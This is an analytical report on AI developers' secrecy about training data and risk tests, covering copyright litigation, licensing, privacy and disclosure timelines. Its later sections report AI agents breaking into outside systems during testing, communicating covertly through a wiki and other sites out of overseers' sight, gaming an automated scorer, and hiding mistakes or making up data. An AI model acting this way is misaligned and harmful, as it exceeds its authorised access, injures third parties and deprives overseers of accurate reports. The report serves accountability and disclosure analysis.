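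That explanation does not work for training data, because everyone knows that a developer must have some idea of what its crawler collected. Smith notes that where managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosing it is the likelier reason for silence. That cost depends largely on how the firm's good news affects its competitors. News of an advantage they cannot copy may discourage them, so the firm is happy to publish it, as developers do with benchmark scores. But competitors can use a recipe for good training data themselves, so publishing it puts the firm at a disadvantage. The better the recipe, the more a rival gains by reading it, so the developer with the best one could have the strongest reason to keep quiet. That is the reverse of unravelling, where the best firm discloses first. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which outsiders can act on good news to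 a firm's disadvantage, and the firm may therefore disclose only middling results.

Disclosures can also be used in lawsuits. A list of the books used in training could help authors suing over copyright, and a bad risk test could help an injured person argue that the developer knew of the danger. Verrecchia's model counts all such costs the same way, since each one lowers what the firm keeps after it discloses, but their effects on the public differ. Money spent preparing a report is gone, but when a rival learns a better method or an author learns that a book was copied, the developer's loss is at least partly someone else's gain.

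## Why do developers keep their training data secret?

In 2023, when OpenAI stopped describing how it built its datasets, it cited competition and safety. Developers have seldom given more detail than that. Most of the evidence about their motives comes from court records, industry objections to disclosure laws, and the conduct of the few developers that do publish. There is good evidence that developers hide their methods because of competition and their sources because of copyright. The evidence for other motives is weaker.

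### What a rival could use

Companies argue that finding out which data makes a good model is expensive, and that a rival could get the answer for free by reading a disclosure. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised this objection in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing on California's training-data law. One industry group also predicted that forced disclosure would help large incumbents more than start-ups. xAI has since sued California, arguing that the law would make it reveal trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

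A list of public websites may not meet that definition. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller call it an "open secret" that the major developers all train their core models on roughly the same material, which is whatever public data they can reach. They expect that if each developer published the domains it scraped most heavily, the lists would be nearly identical. They quote the official data descriptions for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3 series, which all mention public web data, data from third parties and data from users. These descriptions are too general to show whether the three collections are similar, and OpenAI's later form for GPT-6 Astra can't confirm the prediction either, because it lists kinds of site instead of domain names. But the prediction is plausible for the public web, since Common Crawl is free and any developer with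 a crawler can copy the same pages.

The best public account of how a leading developer chooses among that material is *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a copyright ruling by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had assembled a library of millions of books, and its engineers picked subsets of them for the "data mixes" on which it trained successive models. They looked at the books' languages and subjects and at whether the authors were famous. They then compared the effects of using more books, fewer books or different ones. Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, and it came to value well-written ones highly. Alsup found that it could have managed without them, but only by spending more on things like staff writers, engineers and electricity.

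A rival that saw those results could skip the experiments. The table sorts the parts of a training recipe by how much a competitor would probably gain from each.

| What a developer could publish | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Public websites it crawled | Very little, since it can crawl them too |
| Archives it licensed or bought | Approach the same sellers |
| Its use of customers' conversations | Very little, since it cannot get them |
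| Filters and what they removed | Run the same filters on its own crawl |
| Share of each source in training | Copy the proportions |
| Methods for making synthetic data | Copy them, if it has a good enough model |

Competition is therefore a good reason to withhold filters, proportions and synthetic-data methods, but not the list of crawled sites, which a developer could publish separately. Anyone can already study the full recipe for Olmo 3, so by keeping its methods secret, a leading developer protects only what they add to public knowledge. That addition could be large, but outsiders can't measure it.

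### Anthropic's two libraries

A list of training data sources can be very useful to a plaintiff even if it is of little use to a rival. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books, and the case revealed how the company had obtained its data.

Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Anthropic knew the copies were pirated and could have bought books from many places, but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal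 reasons, though it kept the files. In 2024 it instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

US law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and a court weighs four factors to decide whether a particular use qualifies. Alsup applied them separately to the copies Anthropic made for training and to those it kept in its library, and he separated bought library books from pirated ones. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the ruling, gives his conclusion on each factor:

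| Factor | Training copies | Bought library copies | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup compared training to an aspiring writer's reading and memorising many books to write something new. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their work, and he thought training would not reduce demand for the books. He found that scanning bought books was fair because Anthropic replaced each print copy with a more convenient digital one and did not distribute it. But he held that a developer could not excuse keeping a pirated library by later using some of the books for training.

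Under this ruling, a developer's liability for a book depends heavily on where it got the copy, which a detailed list of sources would reveal. Someone using Claude could hardly have found out where the copies came from. Alsup accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that the models had memorised works almost word for word, but Anthropic had software that filtered the output before it reached users.

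The authors alleged piracy from the start, but much of the detail came from discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. They obtained internal messages, staff testimony and a spreadsheet showing the composition of several data mixes. Anthropic took the spreadsheet back in April 2025, and the two sides were still fighting over it when Alsup ruled in June. He held the resulting gaps in the record against Anthropic because the company was the one asking him to find fair use, so secrecy that can protect a developer before a lawsuit can also hurt it once someone sues.

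OpenAI has had a similar experience. *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), a running record on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that OpenAI deleted "Books 1, 2", which came from Library Genesis. In October 2025, it says, a magistrate judge held that the company had given up its right to keep its lawyers' communications about the reasons for the deletion confidential. These are apparently the two collections that the GPT-3 paper of 2020 called only "internet-based books corpora". Authors learned the source only years later, through a lawsuit.

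### Pricing a list of books

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, about two months after the ruling. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The company is paying $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and rightsholders have claimed about 91% of the books. The settlement covers 482,460 books and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*.

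Anthropic had good reason to avoid a trial. In US copyright cases, a plaintiff can ask for statutory damages, which are set per work and don't require proof of financial loss. They ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs as saying that the settlement's $3,000 per work is four times the ordinary minimum and fifteen times the reduced minimum for innocent infringement.

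| Damages per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 (minimum, innocent infringement) | $96 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,000 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum, wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion |

A jury could have chosen any figure in the range that fitted its findings. In his ruling, Alsup put Claude's annual revenue at over one billion dollars, so all but the lowest awards could have threatened the company. Anthropic spoke of much larger sums. Daily Journal's *Anthropic reaches settlement in landmark copyright class action* quotes a claim of "hundreds of billions of dollars", and Bloomberg Government reports a figure upwards of $1 trillion. The larger figure may have come from multiplying seven million pirated copies by $150,000 each, which gives $1.05 trillion. But many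 of those copies were not part of the case. In a later *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* order, the court confirmed that the case covered only books on an agreed list, and a book's copyright had to be registered, among other conditions, for it to be included.

Each additional title on such a list is worth at least $750 to a successful plaintiff, so a developer with pirated books has a very strong reason not to publish a list. Developers that bought their books have less to fear, but they can't be sure other judges will agree with Alsup, so they may stay quiet too. Outsiders then can't tell which developers used pirated books.

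One objection is that the law has no reason to protect a company's wish to keep evidence from people it may have wronged, which is different from its wish to keep a method from a competitor. Secrecy also hasn't prevented lawsuits. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 46 US copyright suits against AI companies by the end of June 2025, and its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists 138 by 29 August 2026. Large publishers can afford to sue on suspicion and use discovery to find more evidence. A novelist without a publisher's backing is more likely to give up, so secrecy probably protects developers best against the people with the least money.

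### The copyright cases in late 2026

The most important undecided case combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others. In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide it without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November and had not yet ruled. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers alone claim rights to 10.8 million works. If each work qualified for separate damages, the legal minimum would be $8.1 billion.

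The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which filed a brief supporting OpenAI, writes in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that the company clearly used the plaintiffs' material without permission. It argues that this was fair use because developers extract statistical patterns from the works and do not publish them. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government has also sided with OpenAI and Microsoft. Since OpenAI's supporters concede the copying, the remaining secrets are which works OpenAI copied and how it got them.

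Rulings from other courts have been mixed for developers. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) reports a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours fair use, but sharp disagreement on other issues. In September 2026, in the first American appeal ruling on AI training, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries belonging to Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed the case did not involve generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon. A lawsuit can also shut down a small developer long before a judge rules on fair use. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the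 lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

### Bargaining over licences

Some developers pay for data, and secrecy might help them pay less. A publisher that knew how heavily a model relied on its archive could ask for a higher price, and one that knew what a developer had paid a competing publisher would want at least as much. OpenAI has signed multimillion-dollar deals with major publishers, partly to avoid litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025). Anthropic had disclosed no such deals as of that report, in September 2025.

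The Bartz ruling shows how little effort a developer could put into licensing when it had alternatives. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations drop and bought print books instead. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued.

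Developers also have a legal reason to be careful about what they say about licences, because each licence they announce is some evidence that training licences are workable. The fourth fair use factor concerns harm to the market for a work, and rightsholders argue that this includes the market for training licences. Alsup rejected that argument, but Stein may not. CCIA disputes the argument in its brief, while the talent agency Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation told Stein that training licences are workable.

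All this gives developers a plausible motive, but no court record or company document cited here shows a developer hiding its sources to bargain better. A company that wants to keep prices confidential can still name its suppliers, as IBM did for Stanford's transparency index.

### Personal data and embarrassing finds

Web pages are full of personal information, so a developer can fairly argue that publishing its whole dataset would expose people a second time. Publishing only a list of sites would expose them less, though it could create a legal problem. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on scraping the web for generative AI. *Neural Network* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarises them.

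Developers often rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for scraping. To use it, a developer must identify a clear interest, show that it needs the data, and balance that interest against people's rights and expectations. The board considers the scale of the collection, the nature of the source, whether the site tried to block scraping, and whether the developer could have used something less intrusive, such as synthetic data. A published list of scraped sites would make it much easier for a regulator or a forum member to check whether the developer met these requirements. Data about matters such as health or religion has extra protection, and the board sees no general exemption for developers that collect it by accident. It expects them to filter for such data before and after collection and to delete what they find.

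Privacy law gives developers a good reason to withhold the data itself, but the same draft weakens the case for keeping its sources secret. A developer may not have to notify each person individually if that would take disproportionate effort. It must still publish detailed information, including its scraping sources where possible.

Developers also fear embarrassment, though this is harder to separate from legal risk. No filter catches everything in trillions of tokens, and a developer that publishes its data lets outsiders look for what the filters missed. Goodwin warns companies that disclosure may build public trust but also exposes them to more scrutiny over security, bias, intellectual property and privacy. Warso and Keller suspect a more political worry. They write that if developers' lists of training data turned out to be nearly identical, the public might start asking how developers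 should share the value they derive from public information.

Critics may punish a careful developer for flaws it discloses, even if its secretive rivals have the same ones. But readers need to know about some flaws. They could not have interpreted GPT-3's scores properly without learning that test questions had leaked into its training data.

### The work of documenting old datasets

California's law covers models released as far back as January 2022, and Goodwin considers documentation one of the main difficulties. Developers trained many models on scraped or third-party data without a clear record of its origin or licence. A company that started with someone else's model may be practically unable to find out whether the training data included personal information.

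The Bartz record partly supports this. Anthropic copied each selected book so many times during cleaning and training that it said it could not practically estimate the number. It also told the authors that it could not count all the copying it had done for its models. But outsiders don't need a count of copies to learn where the data came from, and Anthropic kept good records of its sources. It downloaded catalogues for the two largest pirate collections, which listed title, author and ISBN, and made its own catalogue of the books it bought. Its spreadsheet of data mixes recorded what went into several models. Poor records are a weak excuse for a leading developer that spent years studying the effects of its data, though they may excuse a small company that adapted an old dataset.

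### Why some developers publish anyway

Several developers have documented their data without obvious harm. The Allen Institute released all of Olmo 3's training data, and IBM earned every available point for training data in the 2025 transparency index. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) gave good marks to the training data summaries of two other open models, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Swiss AI's Apertus. They argue that if small teams can write such a summary without being overburdened, well-funded labs can too.

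They are right about the labour. A large lab could face other costs, though, that these developers mostly avoid:

- **Competition.** Neither the Allen Institute nor IBM is defending a lead at the frontier.
- **History.** A team that plans to publish can choose data it is willing to defend and keep records from the first day. Anthropic began its library with pirated books.
- **Lawsuits.** Plaintiffs have more to gain from a company with billions in revenue than from a research group.
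- **Users.** IBM says it does not train on its customers' prompts, while OpenAI, Google and Mistral all draw on data from their users.

These differences explain why large labs disclose less, but not how much of the secrecy is due to each motive. Timing provides a little evidence. OpenAI stopped describing its data before the Authors Guild sued it in September 2023, so neither that lawsuit nor later ones can have started the practice, although the company's lawyers may well have expected them. Anthropic was still calling its training data "a proprietary mix" in June 2026, a year after Alsup accepted its main argument about training, which looks like concern about competitors. But Anthropic also still had legal reasons for caution. The Bartz plaintiffs' *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025) makes clear that the authors gave up only certain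 past claims.

A final victory for OpenAI would be a better test. If higher courts agreed that training on copyrighted work is fair use, a developer that had obtained its copies lawfully would have much less to fear from naming its sources. Details of how it filtered the data and how much it used from each source would still be just as valuable to rivals. If developers then published their sources but kept their methods secret, that would show that copyright had been the main obstacle. If they published neither, fear of copyright suits could no longer be the main explanation, except for developers that had used pirated copies and wanted to hide it.

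## What do developers hold back about their risk tests, and why?

Leading developers publish more about their risk tests than about their training data, but they still decide when to release a report, how much to explain and which models to cover. In the best-known cases of withholding from 2025, Google and Meta released reports on new models late or not at all. In 2026 the most serious gaps in reporting concerned models that developers ran only internally.

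### Late, thin and missing reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the model had come without a system card. Critics said this broke pledges Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card within a month of the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card's information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

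Google did not mention outside testing in the first version of the card. According to a chronology by PauseAI, a campaign group, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but did not name them then or in later reports. A longer report appeared in late June, according to Fortune (2025). When British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust that August, the company replied that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that had checked the model. But Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after release.

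The long wait resulted partly from Google's policy. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, after making the family generally available. By calling a model a preview, Google could let people use it for about three months before the policy required a full report.

Previews also change, and Google said it might update the card as it revised the model. Readers need to know which version each score came from, because even a small update can change a model's behavior considerably. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simulated hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If a developer tested one version and released another, its card could report accurate scores that badly misrepresented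 the released model.

Some companies published even less than Google. Meta never issued a technical report for Llama 4, and Stanford HAI found in December 2025 that xAI and Midjourney had disclosed nothing about their models' risks or their efforts to reduce them. Anthropic and OpenAI now appear to publish the most. Both ranked near the top for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and both have since published detailed accounts of individual failures.

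### Biological risk in a full card and a thin one

Developers often publish too little about their risk tests for an outsider to vouch for the tests' quality. To address this, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, with 28 criteria in six categories. Most importantly, a report should let readers follow the developer's reasoning from the test to the conclusion.

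On biology, OpenAI gave readers of the GPT-6 Astra card a lot to work with. From its published scores on the sixty-question laboratory test, for example, they can work out roughly what happened:

- Astra answered 38 questions correctly, which is 63.33% of 60.
- Counting refusals as successes raises this to 54, or 90%, so it refused about 16.
- It needed 48, or 80%, to pass, so it would have had to get 10 of those 16 right.
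- It got 38 of the 44 questions it did answer right, or 86%.

Astra would therefore probably have passed if it had answered every question, unless it mainly refused the ones it could not answer correctly. OpenAI's decision to treat the test as passed looks reasonable. Astra would have seemed to fail if OpenAI had published only the lower score, and to pass easily if it had published only the higher one.

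But a reader cannot check the unpublished questions or find out whether Astra knew the answers it refused to give. Good answers also don't show that the model would help a novice succeed in a laboratory. A human uplift trial would be better evidence, but none of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index had run one on the model assessed.

Google's older model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not describe the biology tests in this much detail, so readers had to wait for the technical report. In the meantime, they could question the model themselves, but they could not ask the outside testers about their findings because Google had not named the testers.

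The effort of producing details about risk tests is probably not what stops developers from publishing them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with the STREAM criteria, notes that several developers already share many details with chosen outsiders, such as national AI safety institutes. It argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

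### Models that only employees use

Developers usually write a system card when they release a model, so a model kept inside the company may never get one. OpenAI (2026) described the internal model that led the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a research prototype it had never intended to release, and said it had since deactivated and encrypted the model. Anthropic's breaches that year also involved an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

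The public learned what another OpenAI model could do in mathematics about two months before it learned of the model's unwanted behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It later said, in a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that during limited internal use it had observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI may have noticed this behaviour only after the announcement.

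A developer has a fair commercial reason to say little about such a model, since a full model card would show competitors how far ahead it is. That reason is much weaker for a confidential report to a regulator. But developers may have no legal duty to report on these models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not cover the prototype.

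### What the 2026 breaches reveal about timing

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during internal testing and training. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. These cases are unusually good evidence about disclosure because the dates are public, so we can separate the time a company took to discover a breach from the time it then took to tell anyone.

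| Breach | Happened | Company identified it | Victims told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one not reached | 30 July |
| A further case (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

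Tom's Hardware criticised OpenAI for taking ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, but for nearly all of that time OpenAI did not know they were responsible. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and a day later staff found evidence that its agents were responsible.

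But OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to The Next Web, in late May one of its teams saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and testing continued after an alert in June. The public learned of both on 26 August, when OpenAI released a 37-page report on the breach. OpenAI had mentioned some unintended internet use before July, including in its documents on GPT-5.6. Its admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response was still damaging, and the company deserves credit for publishing it.

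OpenAI was also slow to give details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the long technical account that Hugging Face released on 29 July with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI's August report was fuller, but it gave results without methods. It contained no code and omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, so readers cannot tell how far those instructions contributed to what happened. OpenAI did give about 1,300 transcripts to two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on the same day.

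### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

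OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Australian agencies caused some of the remaining delay. Staff at Services Australia did not see the email until the next day and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI's email. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports officials' anger at how long OpenAI took to disclose the breach. The complaint is fair for the month before the email, but the agencies were also slow to pass the news on.

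### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

From mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered this in late August and took it to Reuters, which published their findings in early September. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. A spokesperson said that the company had disclosed relevant incidents and that this one was unrelated to Hugging Face.

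OpenAI explained its approach more fully in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it had long treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as a research question to cover in papers and system cards. It said it handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident and promptly notified the victim and the public. It treated the wiki as a research matter and considered it similar to cases it had already described.

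This explanation is plausible, and it helps explain how a company can stay quiet without deciding to hide anything. A researcher might learn little from one more example of a known behaviour. But the people who run the website have their own reasons to want to know about it, and OpenAI didn't account for them in its categories. The explanation also doesn't fit the Medicare case well, because breaking into a government server is plainly a security incident.

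On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that outside investigators had found more than ten such sites besides the wiki. They noted that the activity fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

### What the companies volunteered

Anthropic disclosed its breaches more quickly after finding them. It began looking for them on 23 July, after reading OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covered a search of 141,006 test runs. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the breaches and might never have known about them without Anthropic's search.

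Publishing quickly led Anthropic to make mistakes that it later corrected. In July it described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because its models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after a closer study found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models claimed to believe. It had also missed a fourth breach, from January. After finding it, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

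Before July, Anthropic had records of these breaches but did not know about them. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, although earlier system cards described milder forms of the same behaviour. A regulator who had asked in June for everything the company knew would have learned nothing about the January breach. The same applies to the Medicare portal case, which OpenAI discovered while reviewing billions of past runs. A duty to disclose has little effect in such cases unless developers also have to search their records.

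OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to report more regularly. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports on unwanted behaviour from the previous six months. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI had published a total of 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). It rated two of the newest cases critical but had not found or disclosed them for months. Anthropic is setting up a regular reporting process, with criteria for what it reports and when.

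These are real improvements, but the companies write the criteria and can change them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover such incidents and that voluntary disclosure has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

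### Which reasons for silence hold up?

Developers have several possible reasons for withholding test results, and most of them apply to the public more than to a regulator.

| Reason | Does it justify withholding from the public? | From a regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Details could help attackers | Yes, for dangerous methods and unrepaired flaws | No, if the regulator can keep them secure |
| Developers could train on the tests | Yes, for questions and exact scoring rules | No |
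| The release date is too close | Only for unfinished analysis | No |
| Written warnings could be used in court | Rarely | No |
| The results are embarrassing | No | No |

The strongest reason for withholding test details is that attackers could use them. A detailed account of where a model helped with a dangerous biological procedure could help someone attempting it. Details of a software flaw can also help attackers until someone repairs it. When OpenAI's agents found flaws in another company's software, OpenAI reported them to that company, which could fix them. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, but released one, lightly redacted, so others could study it.

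But much of what developers leave out, such as the name of an outside tester, the pass mark for a test or the date a company ran it, would not help anyone carry out an attack or build a weapon. Hugging Face included lines of code in its account of the July attack, although it was the victim and had reason to worry about another one. That makes it harder to defend the lack of technical detail in OpenAI's report on security grounds alone.

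Developers are also right to protect test questions, because a model can score well from memory if the answers get into its training data. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but training on the questions from a test of conduct can make it look safer than it is, which is the worse mistake. Scoring rules need some protection too, since METR and Redwood concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer.

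This justifies keeping the test questions private, but not the rest of the method. A developer can still publish a few sample questions, the number of questions, how it prompted the model and which version it tested. A regulator with enough staff and computing power could hold the full set of questions and rerun the test.

Deadlines help explain why developers publish test results late, but they are a weak excuse because developers choose their own release dates. If the tests are finished, a developer can publish the scores, and if they aren't, customers would want to know that before they start using the model. Anthropic published its first account six days after identifying its three breaches, while it was still investigating. It later had to correct that account, but the victims and the public were better off with an early report than with none.

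Legal risk is harder to judge, because a company that withholds something on its lawyers' advice is unlikely to say so. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, the Reuters report on the wiki included claims that OpenAI's legal team had discouraged an investigation, and OpenAI disputed those claims. OpenAI did publish the warnings it had missed in May and June, so legal caution does not always prevent disclosure. But the breach was already public by then, and a report was hard to avoid.

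Fear of lawsuits could also discourage a developer from running a test or recording the result, and then nobody would learn of the danger. That is a reason to design reporting rules carefully, perhaps by limiting how a regulator may use the information it receives, but it does not justify withholding a known danger from the regulator.

The timing of the wiki case suggests that embarrassment may have been a motive, though this is hard to prove. OpenAI kept quiet about the case while facing heavy criticism over Hugging Face. Openness can bring bad publicity here too, as OpenAI's 19 published cases did. But an embarrassing disclosure can also be useful to others. Anthropic found its own breaches because OpenAI had published, and it urged other developers to search their records as well.

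## Why do AI companies resist rules made by others?

OpenAI and Anthropic report their models' misbehaviour using criteria they write and can change. A law would let someone else set the criteria and could let a government stop a release. By late 2026, few leading companies still opposed all regulation. The companies disagreed more about who should make the rules, which companies the rules should cover, and whether a regulator should be able to block a model.

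### The arguments against new rules

American companies complain that every state could write its own AI law. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes this case for the company in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argues that differing state laws are hard for regulators to enforce and take up staff time that developers could spend on safety, especially at small companies. He also thinks federal experts, who can see classified information, should handle national security risks. OpenAI wants Congress to pass one national law on frontier safety that would preempt (override) state laws on the same risks.

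So far, though, the main state laws on frontier safety are much alike, so a patchwork of differing rules in this area is mostly a prediction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that their scopes are nearly identical. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), describes these laws and a similar one in Illinois as an emerging consensus.

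*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, warns that preemption by Congress could remove the state laws years before the federal tests meant to replace them are ready. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one the company has proposed.

Companies have a better argument when they say the tests are immature. OpenAI wants the government to build up CAISI's expertise before making its evaluations compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology agrees that experts have no settled way to measure loss of control over a model, or even its usefulness in a cyberattack. A regulator relying on such tests could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. But developers already use similar tests to decide that their own models are safe to release. Outsiders could help find the tests'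 flaws if they saw the results, so unreliability is a poor reason to withhold them, even though it is a good reason not to give a regulator an automatic veto.

Rules can also go out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why Anthropic did not ask for stricter laws earlier. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A detailed law written in 2023 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Cybersecurity law gives this argument some support. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed an act on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, there was still no settled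 definition of an incident that companies must report.

But Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason not to wait too long. Amodei proposed starting with transparency laws, which reveal risks as they emerge, and adding binding rules once the risks are clear. He thinks the risks are now clear, because Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure. Legislators can also leave the details to a body that updates them. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes revising the tests perhaps every quarter.

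### Small firms, open models and China

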